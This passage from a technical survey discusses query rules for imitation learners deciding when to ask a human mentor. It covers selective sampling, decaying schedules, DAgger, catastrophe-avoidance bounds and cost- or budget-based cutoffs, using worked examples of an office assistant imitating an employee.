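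Ignoring the message sounds wasteful, but in the worst case no rule does better, as Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, point out. They looked for a rule that keeps the worst-case guarantee and asks less when the problem is easy. Let x be the weighted share of policies that predict "send". If one policy is perfect, the imitator can follow the majority and ask with probability

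−1 / log₂(min(x, 1 − x))

and never when the policies are unanimous. It then makes at most log₂ N mistakes in expectation, as if it had asked every time. The query probability is 1 for an even split, 1/2 if a quarter of the policies dissent, and still 10 percent if only one in 1,024 does. It falls so slowly because a tiny minority that turns out to be right eliminates nearly all of the other policies.

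When no policy is perfect, the lowest query probability that preserves the usual bound approaches 4x(1 − x) over long runs. Castro and colleagues suggest adding √(8 ln N / T)/3 to be safe. For a thousand policies and 10,000 messages, this adds about 2.5 percentage points. The query probability never falls below that amount, which alone would use about 250 of the employee's 300 monthly answers. If the best policy's error rate on each message is at least Δ lower than every other policy's, the rule needs roughly √T/Δ² queries, ignoring logarithms. For Δ = 0.1, that means querying on essentially every message in a run of 10,000, but on only about one in ten in a run of a million.

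### Asking more often when the margin is small

Many practical classifiers don't keep a list of policies. They compute a single number, the margin, whose sign gives the decision and whose size gives some idea of how clear the decision is. For these, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, proposed asking with probability

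b / (b + |margin|)

where b is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With b = 1, the query probability is 1 at a margin of 0, one half at a margin of 1, and 1 percent at a margin of 99. It never reaches zero.

Their main example is the perceptron, which multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and adds up the results to get the margin. If an answer shows that the margin's sign was wrong, the perceptron adds the message's features to the weights or subtracts them, depending on the right answer. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

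Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bounded the expected number of mistakes, including those nobody sees. Suppose some linear rule u classifies every message correctly with a margin of at least γ, and no message has a length greater than X. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

‖u‖² (2b + X²)² / (8bγ²)

With b = X²/2, this equals (‖u‖X/γ)², the classical bound for a perceptron that sees every answer. For ‖u‖ = X = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes. If b is one tenth of X²/2, the bound rises to about 300, and the imitator asks about one tenth as often at large margins.

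The reason for the formula's shape is in the proof, where each observed mistake uses up b + |margin| of a fixed allowance. Confident mistakes use up more because they correct the weights more. Since a mistake is observed with probability b/(b + |margin|), each one uses up b in expectation, however confident the imitator was.

The theorem doesn't give the number of queries the imitator will make, which depends on the margins it meets. In 2006 experiments with text documents, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that their classifiers predicted about as well as fully supervised ones with substantially fewer answers. A value of b good enough for the bound therefore did not force a query on nearly every step, as they acknowledged one might suspect it would. The bound is also loose for large b. At ten times the best value it again triples, even though the imitator asks more often and in the limit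 becomes the ordinary perceptron. The paper includes a version that adjusts b as mistakes accumulate and needs no advance knowledge of the data.

Neither the margin nor the split x separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so even a well-trained classifier has a margin near zero for newsletters and keeps asking about them. The formula 4x(1 − x) assumes that each policy makes a definite prediction. If the office used the posterior average as x instead, every newsletter would trigger a query.

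### Asking where the remaining candidates disagree

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) avoids that problem. The learner starts with a list of candidates and a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction. For each message, it does the following.

1. It estimates every candidate's average loss from the answers so far, each with a weight of one over its query probability.
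2. It drops candidates whose estimated loss exceeds the lowest estimate by more than a slack, √((8/t) × ln(2t(t+1)N²/δ)), where t is the number of messages so far and δ the tolerated probability of failure.
3. It asks with a probability equal to the largest difference in loss between any two remaining candidates, over all possible answers.

The office's models agree about newsletters, so their losses are equal there and the learner never asks. For complaints, if the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer (1 for "send", 0 for "hold"), the query probability is 0.8 with all three models, the same as θ, and 0.17 with only models 1 and 2, where θ is 0.1.

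This slack has the same role as α in the top set. If the messages are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best candidate is never dropped, and any two that remain differ in true loss by at most twice the slack. The guarantee doesn't require the correct model to be on the list. It depends only logarithmically on the number of candidates and not at all on the prior weight of the truth, whereas the top-set theorem's failure probability is α/w.

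The drawback is slower learning. With three models, δ = 5 percent and model 3 true, the learner drops model 1 after about 340 complaints and model 2 after about 630. By then it has asked about 490 times. The Bayesian imitator with α = 0.005 stopped asking after five "hold" answers, because it assumed the models' probabilities were correct.

Under suitable conditions, the expected number of queries is roughly

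(loss of the best candidate) × T + √(T ln N)

With a best loss of 0.05, a thousand candidates and 10,000 messages, this is 500 + 260, or about 760. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that no active learner can avoid the first term in general, so if no candidate predicts the employee well, the query load can grow in proportion to the number of messages.

For other randomised triggers, they proved that the weighted estimates converge to the true losses for any finite list of candidates, as long as the query probability never falls below some minimum p. But the number of answers needed can be up to 2/p² times what ordinary supervised learning needs. If p is 10 percent, that factor is 200.

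### The cost of a coin at a dangerous step

All of these guarantees concern the number of errors, so an error that loses the client counts the same as a clumsy sentence. If the imitator decides at random whether to ask about a dangerous message, it will sometimes act when it had good reason to ask. Suppose there are twenty complaints in a month that would each be disastrous to send. If the imitator asks about each with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it with the average probability of 0.883, the chance that it sends at least one is 98 percent. To bring this below 1 percent, it would have to ask with a probability above 0.999, which is almost the same as a hard cutoff.

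The minimum rule removes this risk only if a model in the top set gives the dangerous action a probability of exactly zero.

Clients can manipulate both kinds of trigger. With a randomised trigger, a client who wants an improper refund can resend the same request until the imitator happens not to query, which takes ten attempts on average at a query probability of 0.9. With a hard cutoff, a client who has found a wording just below it succeeds every time. The randomised trigger has the advantage only if nobody can predict the coin toss, so the theorem on the margin rule requires each message to be fixed before the imitator tosses the coin for it.

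An office can use a cutoff to catch the messages it worries about and have the imitator ask about a random sample of the rest, as *ASkDAgger* does. If 200 messages a month exceed the cutoff and the imitator asks about 1 percent of the other 9,800, the employee answers about 298. Answers to messages above the cutoff then get a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 100, so the error estimate still covers every message.

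### Coins for learning, a distance cutoff for safety

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) proves that combining random and deterministic queries works. The algorithm asks at random to learn which policy the mentor follows, and always asks when a situation is unfamiliar.

Both triggers depend on a small number ε, which the designer chooses. The random query probability is p = 1/√(εT), and the distance cutoff is ε^(1/n), where n is how many numbers describe each situation. The algorithm replaces the known class of possible mentor policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list a weight of 1. It then repeats the following steps.

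1. With probability p, it queries the mentor. It multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by e^(−η), where η is p²/√2 or √(p ln N / 2T), whichever is larger, and N is the length of the list. It adopts a policy that agrees best with the answer for this step.
2. If the coin didn't call for a query, it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights.
3. It looks up what the policy would do, and finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that same action.
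4. If that situation is farther away than ε^(1/n), or if there is none, it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the situation with the answer.
5. Otherwise it takes the policy's action.

Step 3 compares only cases with the same action. If the policy proposes to send a letter, it can go ahead only if that letter is close to one the employee sent. A nearly identical letter that she held back does not count as a reason to send it.

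The weights change only after random queries, which are equally likely in every situation and so test all policies fairly. If the weights also changed after queries triggered by unfamiliar situations, the sample would be biased, and a policy that is good at rare cases might gain more weight than one that is right nearly everywhere.

The total excess risk of catastrophe is at most the number of mistakes times the most risk that any one mistake adds. The coin limits the expected number of mistakes to 2 ln N / p² if the mentor's policy is on a finite list of N. Under the similarity assumption, the distance cutoff ensures that each mistake adds at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk. With a million steps, n = 1, p = 0.1, a thousand policies and L = 1, there are at most about 1,400 mistakes in expectation, each adding at most 0.0001, so the total is at most 0.14. Without the cutoff, any of those 1,400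 mistakes could be fatal. If the imitator used only the cutoff, the proof would not limit the number of mistakes, and a million mistakes that each added 0.0001 would make catastrophe practically certain.

To bound the number of queries, Plaut and colleagues had to count how often step 4 applies. A nearby stored situation with a different action doesn't prevent a query, so the situations that trigger this step need not all be far apart. They therefore separate the cases in which the policy's proposal was wrong, which the coin already limits, from those in which it was right. When the proposal was right, situations with the same mentor action must be more than ε^(1/n) apart, so only about 1/ε of them fit into a region of ordinary size.

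To make both the regret and the query rate go to zero, the paper sets ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The table shows the results for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming that situations are at most a distance of 1 apart.

| Numbers per situation (n) | p | Distance cutoff | Random queries | Limit on distance queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
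| 4 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 460,000 | 220,000 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 720,000 | 520,000 | 0.5 |

With one number per situation, such as the amount of a refund, the agent handles nearly nine in ten steps by itself and adds about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. With four (n = 4), the mentor handles about half the steps or more, and the added risk is 20 points. Reducing the regret to 0.01 with n = 4 would take 10¹⁸ steps. The full bound also contains a factor of log T, about 14 here, which raises the first regret to 0.14. It makes the other two meaningless by raising them above 1, the maximum possible regret.

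For the office's 10,000 messages and n = 1, p is 0.22, which gives about 2,200 random queries a month, seven times the employee's limit. The weights also change slowly. In the million-step run with n = 1, each disagreement lowers a policy's weight by 0.7 percent, so the weight falls a thousandfold only after nearly a thousand observed mistakes. A Bayesian imitator that assumes the mentor never acts at random would discard the policy after one mistake. The slow rate suits a worst-case analysis in which even the best policy on the list may be slightly wrong, but it makes the mentor answer many questions that a learner with stronger assumptions about the mentor would skip.

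### When actions change later situations

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extended this algorithm to irreversible environments. The agent must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start.

The proof uses three conversions. The first turns a learner that sees every answer into one that sees a random fraction k/T, by the result on constant rates above. The second adds a distance cutoff, here written r, to produce an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that any agent with a small enough total risk of catastrophe, whatever the catastrophe is, also earns nearly the mentor's reward.

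The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. The first is how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, if the mentor took over in each. The second is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the situations the agent reaches. To bound the first part, the proof treats any departure from what would have happened under the mentor as the "catastrophe". A single departure can lose at most the reward of all T steps, so the lost reward is at most about T times the catastrophe bound. If that bound tends to zero, the loss per step does too.

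The new tuning is k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). For a million steps and n = 1, again ignoring constants, the agent makes about 32,000 random queries and uses a distance cutoff of 0.001. Its excess risk of catastrophe is about 0.03, and it loses about 3 percent of the reward. For n = 4, it makes about 250,000 random queries, its excess risk is 0.25 and it loses 25 percent of the reward. The earlier algorithm had lower risks, 0.01 for n = 1 and 0.2 for n = 4, but needed 100,000 and 460,000 random queries. The number of mistakes now grows as 1/p instead of 1/p², a factor of 10 instead of 100 at p = 0.1, because the new analysis uses the fact that the mentor's policy is in the known class.

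This version separates the coin flip from the distance cutoff more clearly. The agent computes what it would do without help, measures the distance, and asks for help if the situation is unfamiliar. It updates the weights with probability k/T on every step, including unfamiliar ones, so the cutoff doesn't affect which answers count toward the weights.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Covering the space of policies takes too much computation, and the agent has to measure distances perfectly, although detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. The dependence on n is just as serious. If each letter is described by a hundred numbers, which is few for a language model's internal representation, the bound allows queries on 93 percent of a million steps. Much of this is due to the assumption that the agent starts with no examples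 and has to cover the whole space with the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that a stock of earlier examples could improve the bounds significantly, and an office with years of the employee's correspondence would have one.

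## Fixed and decaying schedules

Most imitators ask less often over time. The designer can lower the query probability on a set schedule, for example to 1/√t on message number t, or keep every setting fixed and let the query rate fall as the posterior sharpens. Lowering the query threshold over time has the opposite effect, making the imitator ask about more messages.

### Constant settings

With a fixed α, the query rate falls by itself. In the travel-agency simulation of Cohen and colleagues, α stayed at 10⁻¹⁴ for all 32,768 steps. The most frequent client makes a request on one step in four, so by the earlier count of 140 answers per client, queries about that client would end after roughly 600 steps. Lowering α later can make the query rate rise again. In the complaints example, the imitator with α = 0.005 stopped asking after five "hold" answers. If the office then lowered α to 0.001,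 models 1 and 2 would return to the top set and θ would rise from 0 back to 0.8.

With a fixed cutoff on total uncertainty, the query rate may never fall, because uncertainty about newsletters stays at one bit. If 500 of the 10,000 monthly messages are newsletters and the cutoff is 0.9 bits, the imitator asks about them 6,000 times a year, but the employee can answer only 3,600 queries. A shrinking cutoff would make this worse, because once it fell below 0.47 bits, the imitator would also ask forever about messages that she sends 90 percent of the time.

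### The arithmetic of a clock

Suppose the imitator ignores its uncertainty and asks about message t with probability t^(−a). The expected number of queries in T messages is about T^(1−a)/(1 − a) if a is below 1, and about ln T + 0.58 if a = 1. If a is above 1, the expected total stays finite however long the imitator runs. The table gives expected queries for the office, which receives 120,000 messages a year. Two of the schedules include a multiplier that brings the expected queries in the first month close to the employee's limit of 300.

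| Query probability on message t | First month | Twelfth month | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 300 | 300 | 3,600 |
| 1/√t | 199 | 29 | 691 |
| 1.5/√t, at most 1 | 297 | 44 | 1,036 |
| 1/t | 10 | 0.09 | 12 |
| 47/t, at most 1 | 298 | 4 | 415 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 2.6 | 0.0003 | 2.6 |

With a = 1, half of the year's twelve queries come in the first 260 messages, which arrive in less than a day. Queries never stop completely, but each further one comes after about 1.7 times as many new messages as have arrived so far.

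When a is above 1, the imitator eventually stops asking questions, and any error it still has then is permanent. Suppose one message in ten is a complaint, and the imitator starts out sending 90 percent of its replies to complaints, while the employee would hold 90 percent of them. With a = 1.5, there is a 77 percent chance that the imitator never asks about a complaint, even if it runs forever.

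A constant query rate also has an advantage in long runs. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* bounds regret over T rounds with k queries by the smaller of two expressions, one proportional to T/√k and the other to T²/k². With a thousand policies and 300 queries a month, the second expression becomes the smaller one after about 13 months, constants included, and the bound then stops growing. With a clock, k grows as T^(1−a), so the second expression eventually becomes the smaller one only if a is below 1/3, because k must outgrow T^(2/3). This is only a rough guide for clocks, because the theorem assumes evenly spread queries.

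### A cutoff that shrinks with time

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, combined a clock with an uncertainty score. They describe each message by a vector x of d numbers with length 1. They assume that the employee's probability of sending minus her probability of holding is a linear function of x. The score is

r = xᵀA⁻¹x

where A is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the current message and all earlier messages with a query. If messages fall into unrelated kinds, r is simply 1/(n + 2) for a kind with n answers so far. The imitator asks if

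r > t^(−κ)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With κ = 1/2, the imitator asks after 10,000 messages about any kind with fewer than 98 answers, and after a year about any kind with fewer than 345.

The shrinking cutoff matters for close decisions. If the employee sends 55 percent of some kind of message, there is a roughly 15 percent chance that "hold" is ahead after 98 answers. With a fixed cutoff that stops the questions at that point, the imitator would keep the mistake. With the shrinking cutoff, it has 345 answers by the end of the year, and the chance that "hold" is ahead is about 3 percent.

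Regret here is the expected number of errors beyond those of a rule that always takes the employee's more frequent action. Let ε be a gap between her two probabilities and N the number of queries. If the gap is at least ε on every message, the regret is at most

(2 + e) ⌈1/κ⌉! (8/ε²)^(1/κ) + (1 + 2/e) (8d/ε²) ln(1 + N/d)

and each message with a smaller gap adds at most ε. The number of queries is at most of the order of d T^κ ln T. For any κ above 0, the regret grows only logarithmically with T, but a small κ makes the constant enormous. The next table shows this for a year with four equally common, unrelated kinds of message, on each of which the employee makes her usual choice three times in four (so ε = 0.5).

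| κ | Queries in the year | Bound on extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 120,000 | 2,400 |
| 2/3 | 9,700 | 3,400 |
| 1/2 | 1,380 | 11,000 |
| 1/3 | 190 | none below 120,000 |

The bound is loose in such an easy case. With κ = 1/3, the imitator has 48 answers about each kind by the end of the year, and the chance that her rarer choice leads among them is below one in a thousand. A related rule with a preset target accuracy was also far more accurate than its bound required in the 2009 experiments, which used 10,000 random points on a circle.

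Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the simpler schedule of putting all the queries into an initial phase fails if the messages in that phase are uninformative. For example, an office that uses all its queries in January learns nothing about the tax letters that arrive in April. With the shrinking cutoff, a new kind of message starts with r = 1/2, so the imitator asks about the first 345 or so that arrive, even after a year of other work.

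They also give a randomised version, in which the imitator asks with probability r^((1−κ)/κ). For κ = 1/2 this is r, so the rule doesn't depend explicitly on time. With this rule, an imitator that receives 30,000 messages of one kind would query roughly 243 of them.

The score r depends on which messages the imitator has asked about, but not on the answers. The imitator therefore asks as often about a kind that the employee always sends as about one that she finds difficult. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010), in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, removed this weakness by comparing the estimated gap between the two probabilities with an error margin computed from the data. The imitator asks only if the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, which leaves the sign of the true gap in doubt. For a familiar kind of message with n answers, the squared margin is of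 the order of ln(t)/n, so the number of answers the imitator needs grows only as ln t.

Their constants are large, though. With a 5 percent tolerated probability of failure, the formula requires about 2,230 answers for each of the four kinds above by the end of the first month and 2,600 by the end of the year. The shrinking cutoff with κ = 1/2 requires 98 and 345. Its requirement grows by 250 percent over the year, compared with 17 percent for the method of Dekel and colleagues, so their method would need fewer answers only in a much longer run. Their method also has the imitator ask about every newsletter, because no number of answers can show which of two equally frequent actions is the usual one.

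### Richer classes of models

Linear functions are too simple for most demonstrators. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to any class of functions that has a good online regression method. The paper's imitator takes these steps on each message.

1. The regression method predicts the employee's probabilities from her answers so far.
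2. The imitator considers every function in the class that stays close to those predictions on the messages it has asked about. "Close" means that the squared differences add up to less than a fixed slack.
3. It finds the largest difference between any such function and the current prediction on the new message.
4. It asks if the gap between the two most probable actions is at most twice that difference. (The factor is two if the functions give probabilities directly.)

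This query rule does not depend explicitly on time either. The imitator asks only while some function that still fits the data might favour a different action, and each answer can only help to rule such functions out.

Let Reg be the regression method's own regret, which is about ln N for N functions. If the employee's gap is at least ε on every message, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the imitator makes at most Reg/ε errors beyond those of her usual choices. The number of queries is at most

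Reg × (eluder dimension) / ε²

The eluder dimension measures how long a class of functions can keep surprising the learner. It is the length of the longest sequence of messages in which, for each message, some function in the class nearly matches the truth on all the earlier messages but clearly differs from it on that one. For linear functions of d numbers, it is about d, because answers in d independent directions determine the rest. For a class of N functions, it is at most N − 1. Christiano's hard case, in which each message has one model whose prediction differs from the rest, reaches that maximum.

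For a thousand functions and ε = 0.5, the formulas give 14 errors whether the eluder dimension is 10 or 999, but the number of queries rises from about 280 to 28,000. Some dependence of the query count on the eluder dimension is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues describe a class of only √T functions on which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T on some instance.

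Sekhari and colleagues also study tasks with many steps, where an early action changes the later situations. Their imitator tries to match what the employee would do if she made her usual choice every time. Recordings are a poor source for this because, if she makes her usual choice three times in four, only 0.3 percent of her twenty-message exchanges consist entirely of usual choices. They prove that in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows as 2 to the power of the number of steps, or about a million for twenty messages. With live queries, the dependence on the number of steps is only polynomial.

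Their guarantee requires the expert to have a clear preference only in the situations that her usual choices lead to. She may be unsure what to do in situations that only the imitator's mistakes would lead to. In their experiments with a pole balanced on a cart, the imitator did as well as methods that asked on every step, with far fewer queries.

### The decay of expert control in DAgger

The best-known decaying schedule in imitation learning sets how often the expert acts, rather than how often the learner queries it. The schedule is part of DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger trains a learner in rounds. At each step of round i, the expert acts with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner acts. The expert then labels every situation that came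 up, whoever was in control, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. As βᵢ falls, the learner acts more often, but the expert has just as many labels to provide.

The theory requires only that the average of βᵢ over the rounds tends to zero. Schedules of 1/i and 1/√i meet this condition, but a constant 10 percent doesn't. For a task of T steps, the bound on how much the expert's help distorts the situations encountered is uninformative until βᵢ falls below 1/T, which is 5 percent for twenty-message exchanges. If β starts at 1, it falls below 5 percent in the sixth round when halved every round, and in the thirtieth when reduced by a tenth every round.

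Ross and colleagues compared schedules on the video game Super Mario Bros., using 20 rounds of 5,000 labels each and stages about 4,200 units long. Mario travelled 3,030 units on average when β halved every round, and 2,980 when the expert had control only in the first round. When β fell by 10 percent per round, learning was much slower, and performance was still improving at the end, when the expert controlled 14 percent of steps. Halving probably did slightly better than first-round-only control because of the early rounds, in which an unaided learner often got stuck against one obstacle and collected thousands of nearly identical labels.

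Later methods reduced the amount of labelling. According to *When and What to Teach* (2026), SafeDAgger queries the expert only when it predicts that the learner will deviate from the expert, and ThriftyDAgger aims for a set number of interventions. *Physical AI* adds that ThriftyDAgger queries in situations that are either unfamiliar, as measured by ensemble disagreement, or risky, as measured by the estimated chance of completing the task. *When and What to Teach* proposes a rule for web agents that also considers whether the teacher can probably solve the current failure, based on past outcomes. Fixed cutoffs remain in use. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets one once, from unlabelled situations, to obtain a chosen query rate.

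### When nobody knows how long the run will be

Several rules in the previous section, including both algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, require the designer to know T in advance. The choice of T can change the number of queries considerably. For example, the safety margin that Castro and colleagues add to the query probability shrinks as 1/√T. If the office treats each month as a separate run, the margin adds about 250 queries a month, or 3,000 a year, compared with only 860 if it treats the year as one run.

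If T is unknown, the designer can guess a short horizon and restart the algorithm with a longer one whenever the guess runs out, usually so that the total doubles each time. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculated how much this increases regret bounds for learners that see only the reward of the action they chose. A bound that grows as √T becomes 3.41 times as large with doubling, and 3.33 times as large with the best growth factor, about 2.6. For a bound that grows as T^(2/3), their formula gives a factor of 2.7 with doubling. But a bound that grows as log T becomes one that grows at least as (log T)², because each restart adds another logarithmic term. The horizons have to grow much faster to avoid this, for example by squaring each time.

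Restarting works less well for limiting the risk of catastrophe. A risk bound that shrinks as T grows is largest for the shortest run, so the risk from the early, short runs remains in the total however long the later runs are. In Besson and Kaufmann's analysis, each restart also discards everything the learner knows, whereas an office would be unlikely to discard the employee's answers.

The rules of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and of Dekel and colleagues can be used without knowing the horizon, T. Sekhari and colleagues' slack depends on T, but only through a double logarithm. If the office expects the imitator to run for one year and it runs for twelve, the correct slack is only 4 percent larger than the slack calculated for one year.

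### When the employee changes her mind

Suppose that after a year the employee changes her policy and starts sending 90 percent of the replies to complaints that she used to hold. Neither a fixed nor a decaying schedule raises the query probability in response. With 1,000 complaints a month and a constant query probability of 1 percent, the imitator takes three days on average to ask about a complaint. With a query probability of 1/√t, it takes around ten days. With 1/t, the expected number of queries about complaints doesn't reach one for more than 20,000 years.

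An uncertainty-driven trigger responds only if the uncertainty rises, and it doesn't rise just because she changes her answers to familiar messages. Once θ is 0 for complaints, the imitator never asks about them again, so it can't detect the change. A new kind of message can trigger a query, because the models may disagree about it or the score r may be high.

In theory, the list could include models of employees who change, because Cohen and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the whole history. One model might describe an employee who holds complaints for exactly a year and then sends them. But to catch a change on any date, the list needs a model for every date. If all of these models are in the top set, then each day one of them predicts a change that day, and the imitator keeps asking, as in Christiano's hard case.

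A minimum query probability requires fewer queries, but the imitator doesn't always recover quickly. If she changes her mind right after the five "hold" answers, a single "send" in reply to an audit query brings models 1 and 2 back into the top set and raises θ to 0.8. If she changes her mind after a year in which the imitator has asked about 1 percent of complaints and received 120 more answers that fit model 3, it needs about 80 new answers before any rival returns to the top set. That takes eight months at ten answers a month.

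The imitator therefore has to give old answers less weight. If it used only its latest 20 answers about complaints, about six new ones would be enough. But 20 answers can't separate models as similar as 1 and 2. If model 1 is true, θ stays at 0.1 permanently, and the imitator asks about 100 complaints a month, a third of the employee's capacity.

Moroshko and Crammer (2014), in *Selective Sampling with Drift*, built gradual forgetting into a linear classifier. Before each update, the algorithm shrinks the influence of earlier answers by an amount the designer sets. It queries with the probability b/(b + |margin|) described earlier, which depends on the current margin and not on the date. The bound on expected mistakes grows with the total drift, the sum of the squared changes in the employee's true weights. Gradual change therefore raises the bound much less than sudden change does. A shift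 of 1 in a single jump adds 1 to the total, while the same shift in a hundred equal steps adds 0.01. Moroshko and Crammer do not bound the number of queries in advance, and they say the trade-off between queries and mistakes is unclear.

An imitator can also decide when to ask by monitoring its performance. The method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, then waits before asking again. This detects a change even if every model is confident. But the imitator needs a way to measure performance, and it detects a drop only after the damage has happened.

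### Which schedule to use

Constant settings with an epistemic score are the best choice if at least one of the models probably behaves much like the employee and her behavior is unlikely to change. The query load then falls as fast as the evidence allows, and nobody has to guess a horizon or an exponent.

A shrinking cutoff is better if the score measures only how much evidence the imitator has, as r does, and some decisions are close. The designer should start with κ near 1/2 and raise it if the employee has time to spare. A shrinking cutoff suits offices where new kinds of message can turn up late, but not offices where the employee may change her mind about old ones. If she changed her mind about a familiar kind of message after a year of consistent answers, the estimate would take about three years to change sign with κ = 1/2 and no forgetting.

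A decaying schedule makes sense mainly when no usable score exists and the demonstrator is stable. The exponent a should then be well below 1. At a = 1, the office makes almost all of its queries before it has seen a representative sample of messages. Above 1, it accepts permanent errors to save a negligible number of queries.

If the employee's policy may change while the messages look the same, the office needs to keep the query probability at or above a fixed floor and give older answers less weight. A floor of 1 percent uses 100 of her 300 monthly answers and leaves 200 for messages on which the models disagree.

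## Setting a cutoff from a query budget or the cost of an error

Whatever the schedule, someone has to choose the cutoff. An office that can put a price on errors can calculate the cutoff from that price. An office that knows only how many queries the employee can answer can calculate it from that number, but the resulting cutoff implies a price for errors that the office didn't choose.

### The cost rule

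Suppose a query costs the office one unit, about four minutes of the employee's time, and a wrong reply costs 50 units, a little over three hours of apologies and repairs. If the imitator is wrong with probability p, acting by itself has an expected cost of 50p. It should therefore ask if 50p is greater than 1, which means if p is above 2 percent. In general, it asks if

probability of an error × cost of an error > cost of a query

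This is Chow's rule, which comes from early work on machines that read printed characters and can reject the ones they are unsure of.

If some errors are worse than others, each action gets its own cutoff. Suppose wrongly sending costs 50 and wrongly holding costs 5. The imitator can send without asking if the probability that the employee would hold is below 2 percent, and hold without asking if the probability that she would send is below 20 percent. So it asks whenever its probability of "send" is between 20 and 98 percent.

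The p in the rule is the probability of an error that matters. For newsletters, the imitator's choice differs from what the employee would have chosen half the time, but if either choice is fine, the difference does no harm and there is no reason to ask. Also, p is not the same as θ or the disagreement in an ensemble. An office that uses such a score has to estimate from the employee's answers how often the imitator is wrong at each level of the score.

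The rule is based only on the current message, so the imitator asks too rarely while it is still learning. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the imitator has misunderstood a new kind of message and will get every one wrong. Under the rule it acts without asking, since 1 percent is below the 2 percent cutoff. But if 200 such messages are coming, never asking has an expected cost of 100 units, while a single query would resolve the uncertainty at a cost of 1 unit. For this kind of message, the cutoff should be 1/(50 × 200), or 0.01 percent. Once answers can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, the cutoff should return to 2 percent.

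### The budget rule

The employee can answer 300 queries for every 10,000 messages. The office takes the scores of its latest 10,000 messages and sets the cutoff c at the 97th percentile, so that 3 percent score above it. If the office reserves 100 queries for the 1 percent floor recommended earlier, about 200 are left and c moves to the 98th percentile. This rule only requires ranking the messages, so it works with any score, including one that has no fixed relation to the probability of error.

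Even if the mix of messages stays the same, the number above the cutoff will vary from month to month. If messages are independent, its standard deviation is about 17, or about 24 when the percentile is estimated from only one earlier month. If 300 is a firm limit, the office should aim for about 260 to stay within it in roughly 96 percent of months.

When scores are tied, an imitator that asks only above a percentile cutoff may never ask. If all 1,000 complaints score 0.8 and everything else scores lower, the 97th percentile is 0.8 and no score exceeds it. The imitator has to choose three in ten of the complaints at random and ask about those.

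The budget rule also doesn't reduce the number of queries as the imitator improves. If every score halves, the 97th percentile halves too, and the employee still gets 300 queries a month, most of them now about trivial doubts. The budget rule is therefore best used to cap the number of queries, with the cost rule used to determine how much of the budget to use.

### The price hidden in a budget

To find the price that a budget implies, the office needs to know how likely an error is on the last message that the imitator asks about. Suppose the messages of one month look like this:

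| Probability that the imitator is wrong | Messages | Expected errors if it never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 100 | 30 |
| 10 to 20% | 200 | 28 |
| 5 to 10% | 300 | 21 |
| 2 to 5% | 600 | 18 |
| Below 2% | 8,800 | 22 |

With 300 queries, the imitator asks about every case with more than a 10 percent chance of error and handles the rest itself. That is the right policy if an error costs ten times as much as a query. If an error costs 50 times as much, the cutoff should be 2 percent and the employee should answer 1,200 queries. By stopping at 300, the office saves 900 units of her time but accepts 39 more errors, which cost 1,950 units. The imitator is already making the best use of 300 queries, so changing the cutoff within that budget won't help. The budget is too small, and the office should pay for more of her time or a colleague's.

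The budget can also be too large. If an error costs only as much as five queries, the cutoff should be 20 percent. The employee then uses 200 of her 300 answers on messages where asking costs 200 units in total and prevents errors that would cost 140.

If the query budget can't grow, the imitator should rank messages by the expected loss that a query would prevent, rather than by uncertainty alone. A lawyer's letter with a 1 percent chance of an error that loses 1,000 units has an expected loss of 10 units. A complaint with a 15 percent chance of an error that loses 50 units has an expected loss of 7.5, so the letter should come first. Ranking by percentile of uncertainty would put the complaint first.

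### How robotics researchers set their cutoffs

Robotics has the longest record of practical attempts, and most of the early cutoffs were rules of thumb. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), the agent requested a demonstration when it had low confidence in its choice of action. According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the cutoff was three times the average distance between an example and its nearest neighbour. If neighbouring examples are typically 0.1 apart, the agent asks about any situation more than 0.3 from every example it has seen. This cutoff adapts to how close together the examples are, but the factor of three is not based on the cost of a mistake or the teacher's time.

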